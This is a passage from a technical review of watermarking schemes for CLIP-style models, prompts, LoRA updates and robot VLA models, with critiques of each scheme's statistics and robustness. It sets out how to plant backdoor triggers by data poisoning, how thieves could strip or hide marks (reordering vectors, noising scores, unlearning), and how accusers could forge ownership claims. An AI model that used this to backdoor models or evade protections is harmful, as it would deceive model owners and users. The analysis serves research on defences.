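$$\lVert v-t\rVert^2=2-2\,(v\cdot t)$$

The squared distance should therefore have fallen by 0.78. The same conflict appears in the test on a stolen copy, where the cosine rose by 0.116 and the squared distance fell by 0.007. At least one of the two measurements must be wrong, so neither is reliable evidence for the trigger pairs.

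VLPMarker also lets the owner check a suspicious service without the trigger pairs. The owner queries the service with ordinary images and texts, multiplies the returned vectors by the inverse of the matrix W, and compares the results with the original CLIP vectors. An average cosine similarity above 0.4 counts as a match. Tang's team trained a copy to imitate the marked vectors of 3 million image-text pairs, and its average was 0.998. Owners can also give each customer a different matrix to find out whose copy leaked. In a simulation with 1,024 customers, the test identified the right one every time.

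A thief can defeat this second check by reordering the numbers in every vector the same way. The cosines between vectors don't change, so the stolen service works as before, but the inverse of W no longer restores the original vectors. The owner would then have to rely on the trigger pairs, whose cosines also stay the same.

### Can a linear layer absorb the matrix?

A linear layer trained on the marked vectors can absorb W completely. Let w_k be the weights for class k of a linear probe on the original vectors, and a_k the weights of a probe on the marked ones. The second probe gives class k the score

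$$a_k\cdot(Wv)+\beta_k=(W^{\top}a_k)\cdot v+\beta_k$$

where β_k is the class's constant term. With a_k = (Wᵀ)⁻¹w_k, this is exactly the score that the first probe gives to the original vector v. Since W is invertible, every linear probe on the original vectors has a counterpart on the marked vectors that gives the same answer for every image.

For example, a matrix W that rotates vectors by a quarter turn changes the vector (3, 1) of a dog photograph to (−1, 3). A probe for "dog" with weights (1, 0) gives the original vector a score of 3, and a probe with weights (0, 1) gives the rotated vector the same score. Ordinary training on the rotated vectors finds the rotated weights without access to W, because they fit the training labels as well as the original weights fit them on the original vectors.

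Someone who sees only the classifier's labels, or even its complete lists of class scores, therefore can't tell whether it uses marked vectors, because both are the same either way. Zero-shot classification doesn't reveal an orthogonal W either, since it depends only on cosines. A service that lets users enter their own captions and returns the scores would at least allow a test of the trigger pairs.

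Tang's team didn't test classifiers trained on the marked vectors, but the formula suggests that an owner with access to a classifier's weights could identify the customer whose vectors trained it. The owner could run the classifier on vectors marked with one customer's matrix, then another's, and it should work well only with the matrix of that customer. The mark is in the classifier's weights, although its answers don't reveal it.

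### BadCLIP++ as a watermark

An encoder's owner could use the attacks on CLIP's encoders described earlier as watermarks. The owner would check the labels a model returns for either the target class or the errors that remain after a linear probe is trained. The watermark test in *BadCLIP++* instead assumes a service that returns vectors.

While planting the backdoor, the owner keeps a running average of the triggered images' vectors. In the test, an image counts as detected if the cosine similarity between its vector and this average passes a threshold. The team set the threshold so that fewer than 1 in 10,000 clean images passed it, and kept it fixed throughout. The table gives the share of triggered images detected in a ResNet-50 version of CLIP.

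| Poisoned share of training pairs | Unchanged model | After CleanCLIP | Altered images | 8-bit parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 90.3% | 82.3% | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| 0.3% | 98.5% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 98.4% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 99.2% | 99.3% |
| 1.0% | 99.95% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.95% |

For the fourth column, the team added noise to the images, cropped them or compressed them as JPEGs. The last column covers quantisation, which stores the model's parameters with fewer bits. None of these changes hid the mark.

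The rate of 1 in 10,000 is the share of clean images that pass the threshold, not the share of independent models that an owner would wrongly claim. An ownership test also has to show that an unmarked model doesn't respond to the trigger in the same way. This is a concern for BadCLIP++ because the owner designs the trigger so that clean CLIP already places triggered images near bananas. Another company's model, trained further from the same public CLIP, might place them close to the owner's average vector without containing the mark.

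Real bananas are a related problem, because they make up about 1 in 1,000 ImageNet images, ten times the permitted rate. If the clean images resembled ImageNet, the threshold would have to exclude at least nine in ten bananas. A clean set with few bananas would allow a much lower threshold, which would inflate the detection rates.

### GuardVLA: detection with swapped-in modules

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. A watermark that made such a model err could cause an accident. Fingerprinting a model by its movements doesn't identify copies, because good models perform the same task in much the same way. When Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Towards Backdoor-Based Ownership Verification for Vision-Language-Action Models*, an unrelated model scored 0.998 on their similarity scale and a fine-tuned copy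 scored 0.999.

GuardVLA marks the model during fine-tuning. In the main version, a separate network hides the same six-bit message in every camera image, and the model learns the usual correct movements from these images. The owner also trains two comparison models, one on clean images and one on images with other, random messages.

The owner then trains two detection modules. One replaces the projector between the image encoder and the language model. The other is a classifier that takes the place of the part that produces movements, and it estimates the probability that the model contains the mark. Besides an ordinary classification loss, training uses

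$$\max\big(0,\;d(v_c,v_r)-d(v_c,v_w)+0.5\big)$$

where v_c, v_r and v_w are the new projector's outputs for the clean, random-message and marked models, and d is the distance between them after scaling to length 1. This loss draws the two unmarked models together and pushes the marked one away. To check a suspicious model, an examiner swaps in both modules and averages the classifier's output over many trials.

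The detection modules learn to recognise the changes that the hidden message made to the model's parameters. Sun's team call this method a backdoor, although training never links a trigger to a special response. The test runs only with the detection modules in place, so it does not affect the robot's normal behaviour.

In simulated tasks with three robot models, the average probability was at least 99.7% for marked models and at most 0.6% for the others. It stayed close to 100% when the team trained a marked model further on different tasks, and when they trained one with a single camera view instead of two. Sun and colleagues also tried to remove the mark from a model that completed 96.8% of its tasks:

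- Storing the parameters with 4 bits each cut the success rate to 86.4%.
- Training a LoRA update to imitate the original model cut it to 93.2%.
- Training a LoRA update to fool the detection modules cut it to 86.6%.

The probability stayed at 100% each time, but the two LoRA tests were fairly mild. The imitation lasted only 400 training steps, and the attempt to fool the detector gave that goal a weight of 0.01, compared with 1 for the robot's task. A thief who cared more about removing the mark could raise that weight.

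The team also prove that the mark survives further training if

$$L_s\,G\,S<\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

where G is the largest gradient during that training, S the sum of the learning rates, L_s the detector's sensitivity to parameter changes and Δ its initial margin between marked and unmarked models. The left side is the most that training can lower the detector's score. The result covers only moderate training, and the paper doesn't measure these quantities for a real robot model.

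Such a detector can mistake a clean model for a marked one. For comparison, Sun's team tested a variant with the new classifier but the original projector, and it gave an official clean model a 98% probability of carrying the mark. Replacing the projector as well reduced this to 0.01%. A detector that learns from three models can pick up differences that have nothing to do with the mark, so an owner would need to test it on many unrelated models before relying on it.

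GuardVLA also requires more access than the other schemes. The examiner has to run parts of the suspicious model separately and connect new modules to them, which isn't possible through a service that returns only movements. Preparing the comparison models roughly triples the computing time for fine-tuning, from about 228 GPU-hours to 683.

### Which modules the tests cover

Most of these experiments train a new classifier on the encoder or train the encoder further. No reported test covers soft prompts or adapters, although these are among the modules people most often add to CLIP. A prompt trained with a repelling loss, like the one that suppressed attacks on CLIP, might also weaken marks that depend on triggered images.

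In the table, any new classifier on a frozen encoder counts as a linear probe. "Not listed" means the paper's overview of its experiments doesn't mention the module. The overviews of SSLGuard and SSL-WM mention fine-tuning but not which layers it changed.

| Scheme | Verifier needs | Linear probe | Prompt tuning | Adapter | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted mark (Wu and colleagues) | Labels | Tested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested |
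| SSL-WM (Lv and colleagues) | Labels | Tested | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Tested, layers not specified |
| SSLGuard (Cong and colleagues) | Vectors | Tested, failed with labels only | Not listed | Not listed | Not listed | Tested, layers not specified |
| VLPMarker (Tang and colleagues) | Vectors | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| *BadCLIP++* as a watermark | Vectors | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested |
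| GuardVLA (Sun and colleagues) | Internal modules | Untested | Untested | Untested | Tested | Further training tested, type not stated |

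## How can the owner of a prompt or adapter mark it?

The owner of a prompt or adapter knows what task it is for, which the owner of an encoder usually doesn't, so they can train the module on the task and the mark together. The simplest mark is again a backdoor. A small module can hold one, but it will then misclassify every image that carries the trigger. Other schemes avoid this by putting the mark in the scores of made-up classes or in the module's parameters.

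### Why a small module is worth copying

CoOp's default prompt has 8,192 numbers and takes up 16 kilobytes at 16 bits per number. Yang and colleagues argue that its value lies in the computing and data used to train it, and that the data may include medical records or artworks that few people can get. Some developers publish their prompts on sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face for use only in research or teaching. Others sell them and forbid resale. In both cases the user has the whole file, which works with any copy of the public encoder.

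Protecting a prompt matters most when its training images are scarce, because others can't easily train a replacement. The prompts in the SWAP tests needed only 16 labelled images per class, so anyone with similar images could train their own.

*Are You Copying My Prompt?* (Ren, Yan and colleagues, 2024) describes a market in which developers sell prompts to companies that run large image models. Each company keeps a library of prompts, combines a suitable one with each customer's image and returns the predicted class. A dishonest company could use a copied prompt without showing the file to anyone, so the developer could only send images to the service and look at the answers.

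Low-rank updates circulate even more widely. *SEAL* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of more than 100,000 that users have publicly shared, mostly for language models and image generators.

### WVPrompt: a backdoor in a frame of pixels

Ren's team propose WVPrompt, which marks a different kind of prompt from CoOp's. The prompt is a frame of learned pixel values, 30 pixels wide, around the edge of a 224-by-224-pixel image, and it contains 69,840 numbers. The image model stays frozen and can still predict only its original classes, so the developer also pairs each class of the new task with one of the original classes. For example, one ImageNet class might stand for the house number 3.

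The owner adds triggered copies of some training images, labelled with the target class, and trains with the ordinary backdoor objective. Training can change only the frame. The trigger is a 4-by-4 block of black and white pixels in the lower right corner.

Ren and colleagues tested three ways of pairing the classes. The table gives the range of attack success rates (ASRs) across the three pairings for one of their image models.

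| Dataset | Poisoned images at 1% | ASR at 1% | ASR at 3% | ASR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 94.0–99.9% | 99.5–100% | 99.5–100% |
| Satellite images | 216 | 71.8–92.5% | 97.9–99.9% | 99.98–100% |
| House numbers | 733 | 97.4–99.97% | 99.9–100% | 100% |

When 1% of the images were poisoned, the mark was weakest on the dataset with the fewest poisoned images. The three datasets differ in other ways that might also explain this, but Carlini and Terzis found that the number of poisoned examples mattered in the same way for CLIP's encoders.

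The mark usually lowered clean accuracy by less than five percentage points. After ten rounds of further training on clean images, the ASR was still above 82% in every case. Setting the smallest 40% of the frame's values to zero had little effect on the mark or accuracy, while removing 70% or more greatly reduced both. Ren's team tested only image classifiers without a text encoder, so the results don't directly apply to CLIP.

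Their verification test is less convincing than the mark. The stated rule is that a small p-value identifies a copy, but the reported values are near 1 for exact copies and below 10⁻¹⁷ for independent prompts. This is because the test compares the answers of the owner's prompt with those of the suspicious one, so a small p-value means that the two differ. Some altered copies also differ, and one fine-tuned copy had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻⁷. Ren's team still count it as a copy because they set the limit at 10⁻⁷, but whether a prompt passes that limit depends on the number of queries. With 20 images instead of 100, every independent prompt in their tests would also have passed as a copy. The owner could avoid this problem by counting how often the suspicious service returns the target class and comparing that with the rate for unmarked prompts.

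### What a backdoor watermark costs

To measure the harm a mark does, Yang's team count the extra errors on the N images that the owner uses for verification:

$$\hat H=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(\hat x_i)\ne y_i\big]-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f(\hat x_i)\ne y_i\big]\right)$$

Here f̂ is the model with the marked prompt, f is the model with an unmarked one, and y_i is the correct class of verification image x̂_i. A value of 0 means that the marked model made no extra errors, and a value of 1 means that it misclassified every image while the unmarked model classified them all correctly.

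| Mark | ImageNet | Caltech101 | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai's BadCLIP, in CoCoOp | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| BWAP, in three kinds of prompt | 0.69–0.70 | 0.91–0.98 | 0.95–0.98 |
| SWAP, in three kinds of prompt | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00–0.01 |

BWAP, as described earlier, replaces nearly every correct answer on triggered images, and so does the attack by Bai and colleagues when an owner uses it as a watermark. That attack has the further drawbacks that it works only with prompts like CoCoOp's and that its target is a real class from the training data, which an owner who wants to keep the data private would have to reveal during verification.

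The score measures harm only on images that carry the trigger, which honest users will rarely encounter. The danger is that someone learns the trigger and uses it to cause errors. For BWAP, 0.7 may overstate even this danger, because the tests included its made-up target class among the possible answers, and an ordinary user of a pet classifier wouldn't list that class. Yang's team don't report how often triggered images still get a wrong answer when the class is left out.

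SWAP needs no trigger, so its verification images are ordinary ones. Its score near zero therefore means much the same as unchanged clean accuracy.

### How SWAP works

CLIP can score any class that a user describes in words. SWAP uses this to put the mark in the scores of classes that have nothing to do with the task. The owner proceeds as follows:

1. Invent a few class names. Yang's team used "Target 1" to "Target 4".
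2. Choose a secret order for their scores.
3. Train the prompt on ordinary labelled images, so that it classifies them correctly and also puts the made-up classes in the chosen order for every image.
4. To check a suspicious service, add the made-up names to its list of classes, send it ordinary images and compare the order of the returned probabilities with the secret one.

Training minimises L_f + λL_o. The first part, L_f, is the usual cross-entropy loss on the real classes. The second part is the order loss

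$$L_o=\sum_{x}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\max\big(0,\;\varepsilon-(z_{i+1}-z_i)\big)$$

where n is the number of made-up classes and z_i is the score of the i-th one in the secret order, that is, its cosine with the image divided by CLIP's temperature. The loss is zero when each class scores at least ε higher than the one before it. Yang's team set ε to 0.5 and λ to 1. At the usual temperature of 0.01, a margin of 0.5 is a difference of only 0.005 between two cosines.

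In an invented example, a photograph of a dog scores 27 for "dog" and 25 for "cat". Before training, the four made-up classes score 18.0, 18.3, 17.9 and 18.6, so the steps from each class to the next are 0.3, −0.4 and 0.7. These fall short of the 0.5 margin by 0.2, 0.9 and 0, which add up to an order loss of 1.1. Training might change the scores to 17.4, 18.0, 18.5 and 19.1. The steps are then 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, and the loss is zero.

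No cosine has changed by more than 0.006, and the answer is still "dog". The probabilities of the four classes are now about 0.006%, 0.011%, 0.018% and 0.033%. The owner can read the mark from the order of these probabilities, which a user would have no reason to look at.

The loss, as Yang's team write it, does not prevent a made-up class from scoring higher than every real one. Measured accuracy stays high even with the made-up classes on the list, so this seldom happens in practice.

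### Why the order is easy to train

The step between two neighbouring classes is

$$z_{i+1}-z_i=\frac{v\cdot(u_{i+1}-u_i)}{\tau}$$

where v is the image vector and the u's are the text vectors of the two classes, all scaled to length 1. If the vectors of all images share a common component, turning u_{i+1} slightly towards it raises that class's score for every image at once. The prompt doesn't need to recognise anything in the picture. Yang's team plotted the cosines for three made-up classes and found that the whole distribution moved upwards from each class to the next, which fits this explanation.

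A backdoor requires the prompt to learn more than SWAP does, because it has to distinguish triggered images from clean ones and then reverse a correct answer. The prompt can learn this only from the poisoned share of the training set. With SWAP, every training image contributes to the mark, which probably matters when the training set has only a few hundred images.

Adapters could, in principle, hold such a mark too. In its default form, CLIP-Adapter leaves the text vectors unchanged but can add the same small component to every image vector. That component could put four fixed text vectors in a chosen order. SWAP can't mark a linear probe because the probe has no text encoder and accepts no new classes.

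### How many different marks there are

Four classes can be arranged in 4! = 24 orders, so the order carries log₂ 24, or about 4.6 bits. Ten classes give 3,628,800 orders, or about 21.8 bits. The class names are also part of the secret, since someone who doesn't know them can't look for the order.

More made-up classes need a wider range of scores. At a margin of 0.5, four classes span at least 1.5 points and ten span at least 4.5, which could bring the highest-scoring made-up class close to the real ones. Yang's team found that a margin of 0.05 also worked well. That would reduce the minimum span for ten classes to 0.45, but narrow gaps are easier to disturb.

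An unmarked prompt that ordered the four classes at random would match the secret order on one image in 24, or 4.2%. The averages over 11 datasets were close to this, between 2.8% and 3.4% for three kinds of unmarked prompt. However, the individual results vary too much to support the conclusion by Yang's team that the order is completely random without a mark. If each of 1,000 images had a random order, nearly all match rates would lie between 2% and 6%, but the reported rates for unmarked prompts range from 0.05% on satellite images to 8.4% on flowers. One marked prompt reached 15.3% when tested with four names that its owner had never used in training.

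Some orders therefore seem more likely than others with any prompt, as we would expect if the order depends mainly on the text vectors. An owner should first check a planned order on several unmarked prompts and avoid it if it occurs naturally.

The names can be less conspicuous than "Target 1". Yang's team also used real classes, such as "nautilus", "trilobite" and "llama", and variants of real classes, such as "smiling face". The match rate was at least 99.9% in every test. However, each of these marks had only three classes, so there are only six possible orders and the chance of an accidental match rises to one in six per image.

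### What SWAP achieves

On ImageNet, Caltech101 and pets, the secret order appeared on at least 99.3% of images with CoCoOp, MaPLe and PromptSRC. The table gives averages over all 11 datasets.

| Prompt | Images with the secret order | Accuracy on seen classes, unmarked / marked | Accuracy on unseen classes, unmarked / marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoOp | 99.78% | 80.04% / 79.64% | 73.05% / 73.25% |
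| MaPLe | 99.91% | 82.74% / 82.52% | 74.90% / 73.81% |
| PromptSRC | 99.91% | 83.80% / 83.46% | 75.86% / 75.50% |

The largest average loss in accuracy is 1.1 points, for MaPLe on unseen classes. Differences this small may come from variation between training runs rather than from the mark. For a satellite-image classifier with CoCoOp, Yang's team report 65.5% accuracy on unseen classes with the made-up names on the list and 61.4% without them. Adding wrong answers to the list can't make the same model more accurate, so the two figures must come from different runs, and runs can evidently differ by several points.

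The mark also carries over to new tasks. Yang's team trained prompts on ImageNet and used them, without further training, on ten other datasets. The order matched on 99.9% of images on average, with a low of 98.8% for MaPLe on textures. On four variants of ImageNet, including sketches, the match rate was never below 99.7%. This is an advantage over a backdoor with a real target class, which works only if the new user's list includes that class.

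### Can a thief remove the order?

Yang's team tested five ways of removing or hiding the mark.

**Fine-tuning.** A marked MaPLe prompt kept a stable match rate and stable accuracy on unseen classes through several more rounds of training on clean data. Ordinary training doesn't directly optimize the order, because the made-up classes don't appear in its loss. It could still change the order by accident if it turned the text vectors far enough.

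**Pruning.** The match rate fell as they removed more of the model's parameters, but the accuracy on unseen classes fell with it.

A thief who knows the method but not the class names may try to overwrite the mark by training a second one into the prompt. In the case described earlier, both marks were readable afterward, so the prompt carried the marks of two claimed owners.

In the unlearning attack, the thief knows the names and the order, and minimises L_f − λL_o to increase the order loss. After five rounds, the match rate was 100% for MaPLe and 99.94% for both CoCoOp and PromptSRC. None of these rates was lower than before the attack, and accuracy on seen classes fell by at most 0.6 points.

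The test behind the last result may hardly have attacked the mark. Once the classes are in the right order with the full margin, the order loss is zero, and small changes to the prompt leave it at zero. In the dog example, the finished scores meet or exceed the margin at every step, so training would get almost no signal to change them. A thief who trained the same classes towards a different order would get a strong signal until the old order was gone. Yang's team don't report such a test, so it is unknown whether SWAP survives a thief who has learned the names.

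A thief can leave the prompt unchanged and alter the scores the service returns. Yang's team tested this by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every score except the highest. The secret order still appeared on 86.2% of images for ImageNet, 89.3% for Caltech101 and 86.0% for pets.

These rates are surprisingly high, because noise of this size would preserve the order on only about one image in six if neighbouring classes differed by exactly the trained margin of 0.5. Either the finished prompts separate the classes by well over 2 points, which the loss allows because it sets no upper limit, or the noise acted on a smaller scale than the description suggests. Either way, a thief could add much stronger noise without changing any top answer, and only customers who use the lower-ranked probabilities would notice.

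### LoRAGuard: modules that users add or subtract

People who share low-rank updates often combine several of them. They may also subtract one instead of adding it, for example to make a model less likely to produce toxic text. Subtracting an update M = BA changes the model's matrix W to W − M instead of W + M. *LoRAGuard* (Lv, Xiahou and colleagues, 2025) found that subtraction reduced the success rate of an ordinary backdoor watermark to nearly zero. Combining the marked update with five others also weakened the mark considerably.

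LoRAGuard trains two backdoors with different triggers, one for each use of the module:

$$\min_{M}\;\sum_{x_1}L\big(F_{W+S+M}(x_1),\,t_1\big)+\sum_{x_2}L\big(F_{W+S-M}(x_2),\,t_2\big)$$

Inputs x₁ contain the first trigger and should produce output t₁ when a user adds the module. Inputs x₂ contain the second trigger and should produce t₂ when a user subtracts it. S stands for other low-rank updates that the owner mixes in at random during training, so that the mark also works when the module is combined with others. If no suitable updates are available, the owner can generate random matrices with similar statistics.

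As a simplified example, suppose the module lowers the score of "positive" by 5 whenever a text contains the second trigger. Subtracting the module raises that score by 5 instead, and the answer becomes "positive". The owner can therefore tell whether the thief added or subtracted the module by checking which trigger works.

Lv and colleagues tested a language model that classifies sentences by sentiment and the image generator Stable Diffusion. With three other updates mixed in, both marks worked on 100% of triggered texts and on 97% to 100% of generated images, and accuracy on the language task changed by less than one point. With nine others mixed in, one mark still worked every time and the other 68% of the time, but the language model classified only 59% of sentences correctly, not much better than guessing between two classes. When as many as 90% of the update's values were set to zero,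 the two marks in the language model still worked nearly 100% and over 80% of the time.

### SEAL: a secret matrix in the weights

SEAL puts the mark in the parameters, so the model's answers don't reveal it. During training, a fixed secret matrix C sits between the two thin matrices, and the layer multiplies by W + BCA. Afterwards, the owner splits C into two factors, C = C₁C₂, and publishes

$$B'=BC_1,\qquad A'=C_2A$$

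The product B′A′ equals BCA, so the model works as before and the file looks like an ordinary low-rank update. The owner keeps B and A private and can recover the secret matrix from a suspicious copy:

$$C=B^{+}(B'A')A^{+}$$

where B⁺ and A⁺ are the pseudo-inverses, matrices that cancel B and A in this product. The formula needs only B′A′, so it should also work after a thief merges the update into a public base model. An examiner could subtract the original weights to get the product back.

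Recovering C doesn't prove who owns the module, because anyone can factor the same product differently. For example, let B be the column (1, 2), A the row (3, 1) and C the number 4. The product BCA has the rows (12, 4) and (24, 8). A forger can get the same product from the column (0.4, 0.8), the number 5 and the row (6, 2), and then claim that 5 was the secret.

Oh and colleagues therefore alternate between two secret matrices during training and publish the version with only one of them. A claimant must show that the first matrix reproduces the published weights and that the second gives nearly the same accuracy. Forgers should fail because the model never learned to work with their second matrix. But the rule as stated in the main text requires only different weights and similar accuracy, so the forger in the example could submit 5 and 5.01. Requiring the two matrices to be unrelated,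 or registering both before publication, would prevent this.

The removal tests used language models. Oh's team could detect the secret matrix until they had set 99.9% of the update's values to zero, and it also survived further fine-tuning and a reduction in rank from 32 to 1. In LLaVA-1.5, which answers questions about pictures, they measured only accuracy. Accuracy averaged 63.1% over seven tests with SEAL and 66.9% with ordinary LoRA. This 3.8-point loss is larger than SWAP's average loss for any of its three kinds of prompt, though Oh's team calls the two results comparable.

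### Hot-Swap MarkBoard: one mark per customer

An owner who sells the same module to many customers may want to know which of them leaked it. Retraining the module for each customer would be slow, so Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Hot-Swap MarkBoard*, train it once in exchangeable parts.

The low-rank update has n branches, and each branch represents one bit of the customer's code. The owner trains two versions of every branch, a clean one B_i and one with its own backdoor, B̃_i. If s_i is the i-th bit of the code, the customer's model uses

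$$W+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\omega_i(x)\big[(1-s_i)B_i+s_i\tilde B_i\big]A$$

A small network, the router, computes the weights ω_i from the input. It uses only branch i for an image with the i-th trigger, and mixes the branches as the task requires for a clean image. Another loss keeps the clean and marked versions of a branch similar on ordinary inputs, so the owner can swap them freely.

In a module with three branches, a customer whose code is 101 gets the marked versions of the first and third branches and the clean version of the second. To identify a leaked copy, the owner tries all three triggers. If the first and third work and the second doesn't, the code is 101. Assembling a new customer's model takes about 4 milliseconds. A 28-branch module allows about 268 million codes.

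For each task, Zhang and colleagues assembled 1,000 models with ten-bit codes and identified every one correctly. The image classifiers lost less than half a point of accuracy. After further training on clean data, over 99% of the bits were still readable. Each 1 in the code is a working backdoor, though, so a customer's model may contain ten or more triggers that cause errors.

To stop customers from deleting or exchanging branches, the owner adds a random matrix to the base model and subtracts it from the update, so the matrix cancels only when both parts are present. Deleting the update from one image classifier reduced its accuracy from 78% to 1%, and exchanging branches between two customers' copies reduced it to 50%. This protection requires the original base weights to be secret. With a public model like CLIP, an attacker could find the random matrix by subtracting the known weights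 from the altered ones.

SWAP could also identify customers if the owner gave each one a different order of the made-up classes. Four classes would be enough for 24 customers and ten for 3.6 million, without any backdoors, but the owner would have to train a separate prompt for each customer.

### IP-CLIP: limiting where a prompt works

IP-CLIP (2025) uses prompts to restrict a CLIP classifier to authorised kinds of images. It trains the prompt using information about an image's style and content from the frozen image encoder. If the owner has authorised only photographs, for example, the classifier should work on those and fail on sketches.

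The same pattern can help the owner recognise a copy, because a suspect classifier with the same strengths and failures may contain the owner's prompt. This evidence is weaker than a secret order, since ordinary classifiers also make more errors on styles absent from their training. The restriction also affects honest customers who want to use the prompt on new kinds of images, whereas a SWAP mark has almost no effect on that use.

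### Which marks were tested on vision-language models

| Scheme | Marked module | How the owner recognises it | Test on a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WVPrompt | Frame of pixels | Target class for triggered images | None |
| BWAP | Soft prompt | Target class for triggered images | CLIP |
| SWAP | Soft prompt | Order of made-up classes | CLIP, including removal |
| IP-CLIP | Soft prompt | Failure on unauthorised kinds of images | CLIP |
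| LoRAGuard | Low-rank update | Chosen output for each of two triggers | None |
| SEAL | Low-rank update | Secret matrix in the weights | LLaVA-1.5, accuracy only |
| Hot-Swap MarkBoard | Low-rank update with branches | Set of triggers that work | None |

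## How strong is a surviving watermark as proof of ownership?

A surviving watermark shows that a suspect model responds as the person claiming ownership predicted. To prove ownership, that person also has to show that an unrelated model wouldn't respond this way and that a dishonest accuser couldn't have faked the result. For small modules, the published evidence that watermarks survive is stronger than the evidence for either of these points.

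### What a proof has to establish

Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, proposed using backdoors to prove ownership and set out four requirements:

- **Preserved function.** The marked model is as accurate as an unmarked one.
- **Unremovability.** Someone who knows the method but not the secret can't remove the mark and keep the accuracy, unless they do about as much work as training a new model.
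- **Non-trivial ownership.** Nobody can prepare a secret in advance that passes the test on models they have never seen.
- **Unforgeability.** Someone who has only the public record of the owner's secret can't use it to claim the model.

The accuracy and removal tests described earlier cover the first two. A claim of ownership depends just as much on the other two, which owners usually protect by registering the secret before releasing the model.

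The owner can do this with a commitment, a short code computed from the secret and a random string. The owner publishes the code with a date, for example on a blockchain. The code reveals nothing about the secret, and the owner can't later find a different secret that fits it. In a dispute, the owner gives the secret and the string to a judge, who recomputes the code and tests the suspicious model. Here, "judge" means anyone trusted to run the checks honestly and keep the secret confidential.

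The random string matters when the secret is easy to guess. SWAP's mark is the ranking of four made-up classes by score, and only 24 rankings are possible. Without the string, a thief who guessed the class names could compute all 24 codes and see which one the owner had published.

The registration date stops an accuser from studying a finished model and then inventing a secret that fits it. If one prompt carries two marks, the verifier can also disregard the later registration, as Yang and colleagues point out. But the date shows only who registered first, so a thief who gets hold of an unregistered prompt could add a mark and register it before the real author does.

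Using the secret in a dispute also risks leaking it, and a thief who gets the trigger images can retrain the model on them to remove the mark. Adi and colleagues suggest planting several backdoors and revealing one per dispute, though the model's capacity limits how many it can hold. They also sketch a cryptographic protocol that lets the owner convince a verifier without revealing the secret.

### A test with 100 images

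In experiments by Adi's team, the secret was a set of 100 abstract pictures, each assigned a random class. The watermarked models gave the assigned class for all 100 pictures. An unwatermarked model with ten classes gave the assigned class for 7% of the pictures, and one with 100 classes did so for 1%.

Suppose an owner sends 100 such pictures to a suspicious service with ten classes. The null hypothesis is that the service's model is unrelated to the owner's, so it matches each random label with a probability of 1/10. The expected number of matches is then 10, with a standard deviation of 3. The p-value is the probability of getting at least the observed number of matches, k, if the null hypothesis is true:

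$$p=\sum_{j=k}^{100}\binom{100}{j}\,0.1^{\,j}\,0.9^{\,100-j}$$

| Matches out of 100 | p-value |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 |
| 19 | 0.005 |
| 25 | 0.00001 |
| 90 | 6 × 10⁻⁷⁸ |

Nineteen matches are enough to reject the null hypothesis at p < 0.01. That threshold is too lenient for a wide search, because an owner who screened 1,000 unrelated services would wrongly accuse about five of them.

This calculation holds even if the unrelated model is strongly biased toward certain labels. Because the owner drew the labels at random, each picture has an independent one-in-ten chance of matching by coincidence. A model that labeled every abstract picture "ship" would still match only about ten of the owner's labels.

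### Many images, but only one model

A targeted backdoor like BWAP uses the same target for every image, and SWAP uses the same secret order for every image, so the images don't provide independent chances of a coincidence.

Suppose a service shows the secret SWAP order on five images out of five. If every image had an independent 1/24 chance of matching, the p-value would be 1/24⁵, or about one in 8 million. But an unrelated prompt might put the four classes in the same order for every image. Then either all the images match or none do, and the chance of a coincidence is one in 24 whether the owner sends five images or 5,000. By sending more images, the owner can measure this model's match rate more precisely, but can't learn how often unrelated models reach that rate.

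The owner can limit this risk by drawing the order at random. For an unrelated prompt, let r(π) be the share of images on which the classes appear in order π. These shares add up to 1 over all possible orders, so at most one order can appear on more than half of the images. With n made-up classes and a randomly drawn secret order, the probability of such a match is therefore

$$\Pr\big[r(\pi_{\text{secret}})>\tfrac12\big]\le\frac{1}{n!}$$

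This bound holds for any unrelated prompt, however biased. It is 4.2% for four classes, 0.8% for five and about one in 3.6 million for ten. With the four classes that Yang's team used, this argument can't guarantee a false-match rate below 1%, even though their test uses a significance level of 0.01. A backdoor with one target class has a similar bound, which is 1/1,000 if the owner draws the target at random from 1,000 classes.

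The test used by Yang and colleagues does at least require a high match rate. For each image, it adds up how far each class is from its place in the secret order, so swapping two neighbouring classes gives a distance of 2. It checks whether the average distance over 100 images is significantly below 0.5. If every mismatch is a swap of neighbours, about 84 of the 100 images have to match.

Unmarked prompts matched on 1.4% to 7.1% of images on ImageNet, Caltech101 and pets, and on at most 8.4% across all 11 datasets. This is good evidence that unmarked prompts rarely match on nearly 100% of images, but it comes from 33 prompts, not thousands of independent images. With no false match among 33 prompts, the true false-match rate could still be as high as about 9% at 95% confidence. Even this estimate assumes that the 33 are a fair sample of unrelated prompts, but they all used the same CLIP,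 made-up names and secret order.

Unmarked prompts seem to produce some orders more often than others. If the owner had chosen one of the more common orders, an unmarked prompt might have matched it on a large share of images. Scoring the same 33 prompts against all 24 orders would show how often this happens, without any further training.

The p-values reported for SWAP are also of little use for judging whether a match is a coincidence. In the test with noisy scores, the match rates for ImageNet and pets were both about 86%, but the p-values were 3 × 10⁻⁵⁷ and 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. They probably differ because the two tests used different numbers of images, although the stated number is 100. At these match rates, 100 images would give a p-value of about 0.001, much larger than either reported value.

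### How a dishonest accuser can fake a match

*False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) showed how to pass ownership tests on models that nobody copied. An honest owner trains a model to give certain images the wrong labels, but a dishonest accuser changes images slightly until an unmodified model mislabels them. Such adversarial images often fool other models trained for the same task, so the accuser can register them, wait for a competitor to release a model and then claim it.

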